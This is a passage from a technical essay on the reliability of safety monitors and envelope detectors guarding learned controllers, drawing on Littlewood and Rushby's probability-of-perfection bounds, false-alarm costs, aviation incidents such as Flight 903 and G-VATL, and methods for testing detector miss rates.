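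People who monitor learned controllers would like to do a similar multiplication. They would measure the monitor's *coverage*, the share of hazards it catches, and multiply the controller's hazard rate by the share the monitor misses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this on a simulated car. They took a neural network controller at five stages of training and drove each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without a monitor that used a laser sensor and conventional code to trigger emergency braking. The monitor stayed the same throughout.

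In an experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, a safety monitor's coverage fell as the car's controller improved. In the lightest traffic, the second version of the controller crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor and the fifth crashed 0.29 times, while the monitor's coverage fell from 76 to 57 percent. The better controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and those that remained were harder for the monitor to prevent. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less than the second without the monitor but 18 percent more with it. Averaged over all traffic conditions, an engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 percent. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was very immature and that the experiment shows only that the effect exists, not how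 common it is.

A perfect monitor could not produce this surprise, because it catches every hazard that any controller creates. That is a good reason to aim for a perfect monitor when developers keep retraining the network, even if a good but imperfect one would score well in tests. An envelope detector gets only part of this benefit, because a retrained network needs a new proof. If the new proof covers a different region, the old detector checks the wrong boundary.

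### From the reactor to the braking network

A reactor protection system acts only on demands, but a braking network runs all the time. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to *monitored* systems, in which a complex channel does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm when something is wrong. The rate of undetected failures is then

$$\text{failure rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}.$$

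F_A is the rate at which the complex channel fails dangerously, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss such a failure. M₁ is the rate of failures from mechanisms that both channels use, such as a common sensor, which F_A excludes. Multiplying F_A by P_B1 follows from the same reasoning as before. M₁ is not part of that product because a broken sensor can defeat both channels at once, however well the monitor is designed. A matching formula covers false alarms.

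In envelope detection, the network is the complex channel and the detector is the monitor. If the proof is right, the network never fails inside V, so F_A includes only failures outside V. P_B1 is at most the probability that the detector is incomplete, since a complete detector rejects every input on which the network could fail. The formula omits failures of the fallback, which need a separate term.

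In the regress argument, a detector's benefit depends on m, the share of excursions from V that it misses, and m is hard to measure. This bound requires only the probability that m is above zero, and it uses the worst case for any m above zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network fails outside V at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, that the detector has a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³, and that shared mechanisms fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound is

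$$10^{-6} + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}.$$

Without the detector the rate would be about 10⁻⁴, so the detector makes dangerous failures roughly ninety times rarer. About 91 percent of the remaining rate comes from M₁. Cutting the detector's probability of imperfection tenfold, to 10⁻⁴, would lower the bound only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, while halving M₁ would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer would therefore do better to add a second, different friction sensor than to spend another year verifying the detector's two comparisons.

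The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, and the actual failure rate could be much higher. With probability 0.999 the detector is perfect and the cars fail at the rate M₁. With probability 0.001 it has a fault, and since every car of that model carries the same detector, the whole fleet might fail at a rate close to 10⁻⁴. A regulator who has to approve a million cars might not be content with the average, though a driver may be.

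Littlewood and Rushby regard a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component. They admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities at the time, and they used the cautious end of the range in their own example.

### Small kernels inside large provers

Mathematicians and software engineers already rely on small checkers in this way. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write formal proofs that a computer can check. It usually includes a lot of automation that searches for proofs and may contain mistakes. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, users do not have to trust this automation, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects invalid proofs. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls relying on a small kernel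 in this way the de Bruijn criterion. The kernel can also be small enough for people to verify, as the Candle project has done for the proof assistant HOL Light.

A kernel only moves the unproved assumption from the automation to the kernel, but hardly anyone thinks this makes kernels pointless. Users can trust one small program that many people have examined instead of a large body of changing code.

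Even so, kernels can have bugs. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the kernel is the smallest and most trusted part of the proof assistant Lean, and bugs that let it accept false statements are rare but do occur. Lean's developers fixed two of them within a week in July 2026. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first, which let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Ramana Kumar discovered the second. Users can recheck proofs with nanoda, an independently written kernel that did not have that bug. But *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a bogus result about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that exploited unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda so that both accepted it. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, reports finding and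 fixing one more such bug while verifying a checker for Lean.

An honest user would have been unlikely to run into either of the July bugs. One required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and the other required someone to bypass the part of Lean that normally catches the error. The kernel was still imperfect by Littlewood and Rushby's definition, since a single fault that could ever matter is enough. Their worst-case assumption is that an imperfect checker fails exactly when it is needed. This looks too pessimistic for a road, where the weather does not depend on the checker's bugs, but it is much closer to the truth when an attacker is searching for those bugs.

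The comparison with kernels also makes envelope detectors look better than they are. A kernel's input contains every symbol of the proof it has to check, whereas the braking detector receives only an estimate of the road's friction. Comparing that estimate with 0.7 is a task like a kernel's, but deciding whether the road is slippery is a different and harder task.

Even a kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a kind of cryptographic proof, points out that a misstated theorem "passes the kernel while establishing nothing". A detector can fail in the same way if its engineers give it the wrong condition to check.

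### What the detector is perfect at

A monitor can be perfect only relative to the property its designers chose for it to check. In the car example, the event that matters is a slippery road, but the detector checks for a low friction estimate. If the estimator returns 0.75 on a road with friction of 0.4, a detector that accepts the input has made no error in the model's sense, so the car may hit the obstacle even if the detector is perfect.

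The property's *fidelity* is how reliably it tracks the event. Littlewood and Rushby considered extending the probability of perfection to cover fidelity but decided against it. They treat fidelity as a matter of reliability because a monitored property is a model of something outside the system, depends on fallible sensors, and works better on some occasions than on others. They add that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor for a property that is a poor indicator of the event, a problem they find in two aircraft incidents.

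Suppose the friction estimator wrongly reports one slippery road in a hundred as dry. If these errors are independent of the network's failures, they add 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶ per hour, to the bound, which is ten times the contribution from possible faults in the detector's code. But the errors may cluster on the roads where the network brakes worst, such as those with a thin film of ice that looks like wet asphalt. Because fidelity varies from road to road, the covariance problem returns. In the worst case, the errors add the full 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the detector gives almost no protection even if its code has no faults.

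The reply from simplicity is therefore strongest when a sensor measures something very close to the condition in the proof. Speed comes close, and so does position if a guard only has to keep a vehicle inside a boundary drawn on a map. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the map example in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They call a system "assuredly guarded" when its guard contains no AI and could plausibly be perfect, but warn that a guard is only as good as its model of the world. Guards that have to recognise pedestrians or road surfaces may themselves need machine learning, because perception is difficult without AI, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025).

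### Why a learned detector doesn't qualify

A claim that a detector is perfect needs evidence such as a simple design, a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and tests without failures. Engineers who train a detector from examples usually have no formal specification.

The condition about tests weakens the reply even more. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure during final assessment disproves perfection, and the developers then have to replace the whole channel. A learned detector that catches 99.9 percent of the slippery roads in its final test has missed some, so it is certainly imperfect and P_B1 is 1. The bound then becomes M₁ + F_A, the same as with no detector.

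Such a detector can still prevent most accidents, but its makers have to show this by measuring how often the detector and the network fail together. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues suggests that the makers would have to repeat this measurement whenever they retrain the network.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of guards for a similar reason: it may make their behaviour unverifiable, and assessors need more confidence in the guards than in a learned sensor. In its worked example, only the sensor contains machine learning. An estimator that infers friction from camera images, followed by a plain comparison with 0.7, would fit this pattern. The comparison could be perfect, but all the difficulty of recognising ice would be in the estimator, where the probability of imperfection doesn't apply.

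### When one doubt affects both channels

The derivation treated p_A and p_B as known numbers. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, based on tests, proofs and the developers' record. If the two beliefs are independent, the assessor can multiply the average values, but they may well not be. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in a test might wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and would then have less confidence in the simple channel as well.

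For systems like Sizewell B, Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some common misunderstanding or shared fault defeats both channels, and assuming that the system then fails for certain. The bound becomes

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C) \times P_A \times P_B .$$

With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², this is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. In Rushby's version of the example, P_B is ten times smaller, but the result only improves to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Assessors have reason not to make C much smaller, because the recommended limit for claims about common causes in the British civil nuclear industry is 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence looks.

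Littlewood and Rushby hoped that monitored systems could do without C, because a monitor that checks a simple safety property has little in common with the complex channel. That is doubtful for an envelope detector. The boundary of V comes from the proof about the network, and engineers use the same boundary as the detector's specification. Suppose they used a poor model of the tyres and the limit should have been 0.8. The network could then fail on a road with friction of 0.75, and the detector would raise no alarm, as specified. The same mistake undermines both the claim that the network is safe inside V and the claim that the detector keeps it there. An assessor who doubts the physics needs a term like C to account for that doubt, because neither F_A nor P_B1 includes failures of this kind.

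An assessor can also combine the two beliefs without knowing how they are linked. Littlewood and Rushby credit this method to later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo, and summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. That is a strong claim, but it carries up to 15 percent doubt, and the method puts no limit on the failure probability if the doubt is justified.

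### Settling for almost perfect

Perfection is also hard to support with test results. A long run without failures might mean that the component is perfect, or that it fails once in a hundred million demands. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) recall from earlier work that if an assessor starts with only a few rough beliefs, even infinitely many successful tests may not raise the confidence in perfection that can be guaranteed.

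They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means a failure probability no greater than a very small number ε. The choice of ε depends on how long the system will be in use. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years will face about 100 in total. With ε at 10⁻⁴, it has a 99 percent chance of meeting all of them without failure, which is as good as perfection for that plant.

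The new bound takes two steps. Let p_B now be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is not quasi-perfect, assume as before that it fails whenever A does, which contributes p_A × p_B. If B is quasi-perfect, the system can fail only when B fails, which has a probability of at most ε. Together,

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1 - p_B) + p_A \times p_B .$$

Setting ε to zero gives the original bound. Improving A does not reduce the ε term, because a quasi-perfect B occasionally fails and may do so on exactly the demands where A fails. With ε at 10⁻⁴, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the bound for possible perfection. The method is useful only if ε is well below the failure probability of A.

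In return, failure-free tests can lower the bound on the system's failure probability. Zhao and colleagues work through an example loosely based on an old experiment in which 6 of 27 separately written versions of a program never failed. They set ε at 10⁻⁶ and take p_A to be below 10⁻⁴. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the older model bounds the failure probability at 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the new one at 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. After ten million, the older bound is unchanged, while the new one is about 10⁻⁶. Both bounds hold with at least 85 percent confidence. The improvement seems to need more than 1/ε tests. A computer can run the two comparisons in the braking detector ten million times in a moment, but the calculation requires test cases to occur as often as they do in real use, and nobody can arrange ten million representative encounters with slippery roads.

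The results also depend heavily on what an assessor is prepared to rule out. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻², with ε at 10⁻⁷, the worst-case average for the system's failure probability is about 0.05, because both channels could be certain to fail in the remaining 5 percent. If the same assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B at most 0.1, the figure drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, almost ten thousand times lower.

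A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who face legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few such limits than to describe their beliefs in full. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult and say that an assessor who cannot provide even these limits should refuse to speculate. An assessor could probably name and defend a limit for the two comparisons in the braking detector. Certainty about a friction estimator on an untested surface would be much harder to justify.

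## The reply that a detector can err towards refusing

Completeness requires the detector to reject every input outside V, but allows it to reject any number of inputs inside V as well. The detector therefore doesn't have to find the boundary of V exactly. Defenders of detectors argue that even an inaccurate sensor is good enough, as long as engineers know how inaccurate it is.

### A margin for the sensor's error

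In the braking example, write μ for the road's actual friction and μ̂ for the car's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 0.1. If the detector accepts only estimates of 0.8 or more, then every accepted input satisfies

$$\mu \;\ge\; \hat{\mu} - 0.1 \;\ge\; 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7,$$

which is the friction condition in the proof. Speed can have its own margin. If the sensor reads at most 0.5 m/s too low, the detector should accept measured speeds up to 29.5 m/s. Given these two error bounds, completeness is a theorem.

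The unproved claim is now the error bound. Only overestimates matter, so engineers have to defend

$$\hat{\mu} - \mu \le 0.1 \quad \text{on every road the car meets.}$$

This is an improvement. A detector that accepts estimates of 0.7 or more is complete only if the estimator never returns 0.7 for a road at 0.699, which no noisy estimator can guarantee. So the old claim was almost certainly false, while the new one might be true. Engineers can also check the new claim on a test track, where a single reading 0.2 too high would refute it.

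The word "never" is still hard to justify. If the estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2.3 percent of its readings are more than 0.1 too high. Doubling the margin to 0.2 would reduce this to about one reading in 30,000, but only if rare errors follow the same curve as common ones. They probably don't, because the worst errors tend to have different causes. A camera that misclassifies a thin film of ice as dry asphalt may overestimate friction by 0.6, and a margin large enough to catch that would make the car unusable on dry roads.

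A margin can also make the detector reject roads unnecessarily. If the estimate can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the detector is certain to accept a road only when its friction is at least 0.9. It may reject any road with friction between 0.7 and 0.9, although the proof covers that whole range and many ordinary dry roads fall within it.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, describe the limiting case, a monitor so restrictive that every input triggers a warning. The monitored network is then safe but performs badly. In the terms used here, A is empty, and the empty set lies inside every V, so the detector is complete without any assumption about sensors. But the fallback does all the driving, so the network is unnecessary. A claim that a detector is complete is therefore of little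 use without a figure for how many inputs it accepts.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that is less extreme. It groups past inputs into boxes according to their features and records whether the network's decisions in each box were good or bad. It accepts a new input that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. For each box, the aim is a statistical guarantee of the form

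$$P(\text{error} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta ,$$

which means that the chance of a wrong classification is at most ε, with confidence above 1 − δ. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They also leave to future work how to combine the guarantees for individual boxes with the probability that a future input lands in a known box. Their approach replaces "never" with "rarely", for inputs that resemble the earlier ones in their overall mix.

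### Why most alarms are false

Inputs outside V are usually rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 lies outside V, and that the detector rejects 99 percent of those inputs and 2 percent of the inputs inside V. Out of a million inputs:

| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside V (1,000) | 990 | 10 |
| Inside V (999,000) | 19,980 | 979,020 |

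The detector raises 20,970 alarms, and 19,980 of them, about 95 percent, are false. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

A more cautious detector makes this worse. Suppose a wider margin raises the detection rate to 99.9 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent. Missed detections fall from 10 to 1 per million inputs, while false alarms rise from 19,980 to 49,950. That is 3,330 more false alarms for each missed detection avoided, so the wider margin is worthwhile only if a missed detection does more than 3,330 times as much harm as a false alarm. This may well be true if a false alarm slows the car slightly and a missed detection ends in a crash, but it is much less likely if each false alarm makes the car brake hard on a motorway.

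These figures also depend on what counts as one input. If the car checks its sensors ten times a second and the errors are independent from one check to the next, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent means 720 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce this by requiring several rejections in a row before the fallback takes over, but the car then reacts later when the road really is slippery.

A high share of false alarms does not by itself make an automatic fallback unsafe. False alarms matter more when a person has to respond, and Hodge and colleagues list calling a human operator to intervene as one possible response to an alert. An operator who finds nothing wrong after 19 out of 20 alerts has good reason to expect nothing wrong after the next one.

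### The cost of a false alarm

The reliability model of Littlewood and Rushby also covers false alarms. For a complex channel with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby bound the total risk per unit of time by

$$c_1\,(M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}) \;+\; c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}).$$

The first bracket is the bound on undetected failures from the previous section, and c₁ is the cost of such a failure. The second bracket bounds the rate of false alarms, and c₂ is the cost of each one. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause a false alarm, and F_B2 is how often it raises false alarms if it has such a fault. M₂ is the rate of false alarms from mechanisms that both channels share, such as a broken sensor.

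A fault that makes the monitor miss something does harm only if the network also fails, so the small number F_A reduces its contribution. False alarms get no such reduction, because they can occur at almost any moment of normal operation. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that a P_B1 of 10⁻³ is already useful, but that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms have serious consequences. Failure-free testing can relax the requirement on P_B2 by showing that F_B2 is small.

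A deliberately cautious detector cannot use P_B2 in this way. If a false alarm means rejecting an input inside V, a detector with a wide margin raises false alarms by design. P_B2 is then 1, and the whole false-alarm rate counts towards the risk.

In the previous section's invented example, the detector reduced dangerous failures from about 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose it also raises one false alarm every 100 hours, and take c₂ to be the average harm from a false alarm, although Littlewood and Rushby use the worst case. If more than about one false alarm in 100 leads to a crash as bad as the ones the detector prevents, the car is safer without the detector. Even if only one in 9,000 does, false alarms account for about half of the remaining risk.

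### Flight 903 and the displays that went blank

The average harm from false alarms can also hide one that comes at the worst possible moment. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 with 165 people on board, was approaching Miami. Both pilots believed the autothrottle was holding their speed, but it had disengaged. After levelling off at 16,000 feet, the aircraft slowed to below 180 knots and stalled in a turn. It pitched, rolled and yawed for about 34 seconds and lost some 3,000 feet before the crew recovered. According to the accident record at NTSB Reports (1997), one passenger had serious injuries and a flight attendant had minor ones.

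During the upset, the pilots' electronic displays went blank. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the aviation regulator, explains why. To avoid showing pilots false information, the computers that drive the displays check how fast the flight data change. If the roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees per second, the software treats the data as possibly unreliable, and the computer resets and tests itself for several seconds. But the flight recorder confirmed that the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast. The first officer said the displays went blank "when the situation was at its gravest". The captain reported losing them for "2 to 3 seconds", which left only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

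Littlewood and Rushby give a slightly different account, in which the monitor inferred a fault in a data bus and reset the bus. They agree with the investigators about the threshold and the blank displays. They also stress that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. The mistake was to treat a high roll rate as a sign of bad data.

The false alarm did not cause the upset. The final accident record lists the crew's failure to maintain speed and their poor stall recovery as causes, and their misuse of the autothrottle as a contributing factor. There is also no evidence that the blank displays made the injuries worse. But Littlewood and Rushby say the loss of the displays jeopardised the recovery, and the NTSB warned more generally that losing all primary flight information in an upset can critically affect a crew's ability to recover.

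The incident matters for cautious detectors because the upset made the false alarm more likely. A reading above 40 degrees per second probably indicates bad data in ordinary flight, but it may well be real in an upset, which is also when pilots most need their displays. Airbus told the investigators that this was the first report of such a reset during an upset, so a false-alarm rate averaged over all flying hours would have looked very low. A car has the same problem if its detector rejects wheel readings that change implausibly fast, because skidding produces such readings.

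The aircraft had a fallback that worked, but the airline had not prepared its pilots to use it in an upset. It had trained them to recognise unusual attitudes on the primary displays, and the manual's chapter on recovery did not mention that those displays might go blank. The NTSB asked the regulator, the FAA, to require new software that would not reset in an upset and, in the meantime, to make sure crews knew about the problem. In 2002 the FAA published a notice about the same monitors on A300-600 and A310 aircraft, citing an incident in which all four displays lost their data for a few seconds.

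### G-VATL and the warning that never came

Engineers can avoid false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive or ignoring it in some circumstances, but this brings back missed detections. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines over the Netherlands. The tank feeding that engine was empty, though the aircraft still carried more than 25,000 kilograms of fuel. About twelve minutes later a second engine began to lose power for the same reason. The commander opened the valves that connect the fuel supplies, and the second engine recovered within seconds. The aircraft diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines, with nobody hurt. Littlewood and Rushby write that two engines flamed out, but *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the official investigation report, found that only the first ran down completely.

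Two computers normally move fuel between the tanks, one as master and the other as backup. About three hours after take-off, the master lost the outputs that control the pumps and valves and send warnings to the crew. The backup should have taken over but did not, possibly because its own recorded condition was worse. An internal check should also have shut the master down when no low-fuel warning went out, but a software error had disabled it. For almost eight hours no fuel moved automatically, and the pilots received no warning of this.

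The aircraft also had a low-fuel warning that used separate equipment to sense the level in the tanks. It would have triggered when the first engine's tank held between 704 and 840 kilograms. According to Barnett, the tank held 1,000 kilograms half an hour before it ran dry, so at a steady rate of consumption the crew would have had over 20 minutes' notice. But the computer that displays warnings ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and it treated the second one as working because that computer was still sending data on fuel quantities.

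Littlewood and Rushby found no stated reason for this rule. They suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer has data from more sensors than the backup and can judge the fuel level more accurately. This explanation is plausible, but it is their inference, not a finding of the investigation. If it is right, the designers prevented false alarms by making the backup depend on the computers whose failure it was meant to detect.

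The investigation also documents how people got used to alarms. In the three months before the incident, the fuel computers reported faults on about 39 percent of the airline's A340-600 flights. Barnett attributes the frequent reports to two processors inside each computer that were meant to check each other but drifted out of step. A reset usually cleared the fault. The airline told its pilots that they did not have to log a single fault that cleared after one reset, and maintenance crews largely ignored the messages. On G-VATL, both computers had needed a reset before departure, and one reported a fault shortly after take-off that a reset did not clear. The nuisance faults made this serious fault look familiar, but Barnett does not blame the later failure on them alone, since they were so common that other aircraft would otherwise have had the same emergency.

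Barnett recommended that the backup should always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the fuel computers, and Airbus changed the wiring and software to allow this. Littlewood and Rushby instead propose monitoring whether the fuel is in the right tanks. That check could have raised an alarm hours earlier, and they expect it to cause few false alarms. Pilots would respond to a false alarm by working through a checklist, so the disruption would be modest. Choosing a better quantity to measure can thus reduce both missed detections and false alarms, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

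### When the fallback makes caution worthwhile

A wide margin helps if the fallback is safe both on inputs outside V and on those the detector rejects by mistake. A reactor nearly meets this condition, because it has a safe state and an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. An aircraft in a stall has no safe state to enter. A car is in between, since driving slowly is usually safe but may not be in the fast lane of a motorway.

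False alarms cause little disruption if the response is mild. If the error bound of 0.1 holds and the estimate is 0.75, the actual friction is at least 0.65. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) then only has to slow to 28.9 m/s (104 km/h) to keep the ideal stopping distance of about 66 metres that it has at a friction of 0.7.

The fallback also needs time to work. If friction drops to 0.4, the car has to slow to 22.7 m/s to keep the same stopping distance. At a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s², this takes about 7 seconds and 190 metres, during which the car is going too fast for the road. Harder braking shortens this period but makes a false alarm more dangerous for the traffic behind. The margin helps when a road gets slippery gradually, because the detector reacts before friction falls below 0.7, but it gives no extra time on a sudden patch of ice.

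Finally, the fallback should not depend on the same assumption as the detector. If the fallback chooses its speed from the friction estimate, an estimate that is far too high can make both fail. A fallback that always slows to 40 km/h avoids this problem, because at that speed the car can stop within 66 metres even on ice with a friction of 0.1. But every false alarm on a motorway would then slow the car to less than half the speed of the traffic around it.

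## The reply that a detector can be tested on its own

A safety margin is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of the sensor's errors, which they get by testing. Defenders of detectors argue that a detector can be tested on its own because it answers a single yes-or-no question. Engineers can take it onto roads they know to be slippery and count how many it accepts, without letting the network drive. This measures the detector's miss rate, though its completeness remains unproved.

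### How many trials a miss rate takes

The miss rate m is the share of inputs outside V that the detector accepts. To measure it, engineers might wet a track until its friction is 0.4, confirm that value with separate equipment, drive onto the track and record the detector's answer. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

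$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector gets through n trials without a miss, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate, m, is below about 3/n, because a detector with a higher miss rate would do this less than 5 percent of the time. Three hundred clean trials support a limit of 1 percent, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000.

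A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. They also can't keep repairing and retesting the detector until it passes, because a detector with a miss rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ has a 5 percent chance of passing 30,000 trials by luck. If they test ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

Testing the detector separately can save a great deal of driving. Suppose one journey in a thousand includes a slippery road, and the manufacturer wants the detector to miss such a road on fewer than one journey in ten million. Showing this would take about 30 million ordinary journeys. On a test track, 30,000 trials can show that m is below 10⁻⁴, and multiplying by the one in a thousand gives the same result. The track needs fewer trials because the manufacturer makes slippery roads instead of waiting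 for them, so the result holds only if the artificial roads are like the real ones.

### What the trials have to resemble

Slippery roads come in different kinds, and a detector may handle some far better than others. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the slippery roads that customers meet, and the detector misses a share m_k of that kind, then

$$m = \sum_k w_k\, m_k .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses one wet road in 100,000 but half of the roads with a thin film of ice. If all 30,000 trials use wet asphalt, the detector has about a 74 percent chance of passing without a miss, and the engineers will then report that m is below 10⁻⁴. If 2 percent of the slippery roads that customers drive on have thin ice, the true m is about 1 percent, a hundred times the reported limit.

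Engineers don't need to know the shares if they run 30,000 trials on each kind of surface. If the detector passes them all, the limit of 10⁻⁴ holds for any mix of those kinds. This takes a lot of testing, and the limit doesn't cover kinds of surface that nobody listed. The learnability theorems show the same gap in learning from examples.

The miss rate also depends on how far a road is from the boundary of V. Suppose the detector from the previous section, which accepts friction estimates of 0.8 or more, uses an estimator whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would almost never accept a road with friction of 0.4, but it would wrongly accept a road at 0.69 about 1.4 percent of the time. A test track at 0.4 would therefore show almost no misses, and that result wouldn't carry over to roads just outside V. Those are also the least dangerous roads outside V,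 so a single miss rate can overstate or understate the harm.

The trials must also be independent. A detector that runs ten times a second produces 30,000 readings in 50 minutes, but if the car spends those 50 minutes on one wet track, the engineers have learned about one surface on one day. In their study of runway detection, Dario and colleagues found pictures of the same runway so alike that they kept them together when dividing their data for training and validation. Their 2,212 test images show 79 runways. If a monitor had made no mistakes on these images, treating each image as an independent trial would support an upper limit of 0.14 percent on its error rate. If its mistakes depend mainly on the runway, the limit is closer to 3.8 percent.

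Realistic trials are hard to obtain for inputs far from the training data. Hodge and colleagues note that examples can be expensive and dangerous to collect, particularly those that lead to serious accidents, and that safety-critical edge cases are scarce. They also point out that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the evaluators choose. Detectors tend to do worse on samples that look like the training data but differ in meaning. Hodge and colleagues cite one method that identified such samples with over 90 percent accuracy, but its developers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes, which engineers can't do if they don't know what a car will encounter.

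### What the runway monitors accepted

The runway study shows how much a miss rate can vary with the test. The first of its three monitors compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted landing cone, which runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and allows up to 10 degrees of roll. The appearance monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The third monitor compares values inside the network with those recorded when the network was right.

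The stated operating conditions require clear daylight and no fog. The image data came without weather information, so the position monitor could check only whether an image was taken from inside the landing cone, and it passes foggy images taken from there. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to all 2,212 test images, which put them outside the stated conditions and left detection mostly to the appearance monitor. This is close to a direct test of an envelope detector, although nobody had proved the network safe within those conditions.

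The table gives the appearance monitor's results for fog and some other changes to the images, calculated from the figures Dario and colleagues report.

| Test images | Share of images accepted | Share of network errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81% | 80% |
| Light fog | 60% | 63% |
| Medium fog | 21% | 24% |
| Heavy fog | 5% | 4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 81% | 85% |
| Light random noise | under 1% | 0% |

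The monitor's miss rate for fog ranges from 5 to 60 percent, depending on how thick the fog is. It looks perfect on noise only because it rejects nearly every noisy image, including the 68 percent that the network handled correctly. An evaluator could make the same monitor look excellent or useless by choosing the mix of corruptions. Dario and colleagues chose a simple method to illustrate the principle, so better monitors may well exist. They conclude that, with the combined monitors, the system is available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

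The two columns of percentages are also nearly the same. In fog, the network was wrong on roughly a quarter of the images the monitor accepted and about the same share of those it rejected. The monitor reduced the number of errors by letting fewer images through, but it had little ability to pick out the ones the network would get wrong. That may be good enough for an envelope detector, whose task is to recognise fog, but its detection rate does not measure safety.

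Hodge and colleagues write that some researchers make this mistake, treating "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe" and using a detector's accuracy to judge how safely the system will operate. They object that a system can behave safely in unfamiliar conditions, and that even a detector that is right 99 percent of the time can leave a serious hazard in the remaining 1 percent. Most of the research they reviewed measures how unfamiliar data affect the learned component, not what happens to the vehicle afterwards.

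One way to report a monitor's effect on the vehicle is to measure separately the hazards it removes, the hazards it leaves and the useful operation it prevents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) introduced three measures for this purpose, and Dario and colleagues used simplified versions of them. The three monitors together caught slightly under half of the network's errors on the unaltered images, so a manufacturer that reported only the errors caught would omit the larger number that the monitors missed.

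### Testing each assumption separately

A proof often rests on several assumptions, and testing a detector for all of them at once may be impractical. Engineers can divide the work with the method of Ruchkin and colleagues, called confidence composition, which gives each assumption its own monitor. It starts from a logical formula over the assumptions that is sufficient for safety. For the braking car the formula would be

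$$A_1 \wedge A_2, \qquad A_1:\ v \le 30, \quad A_2:\ \mu \ge 0.7,$$

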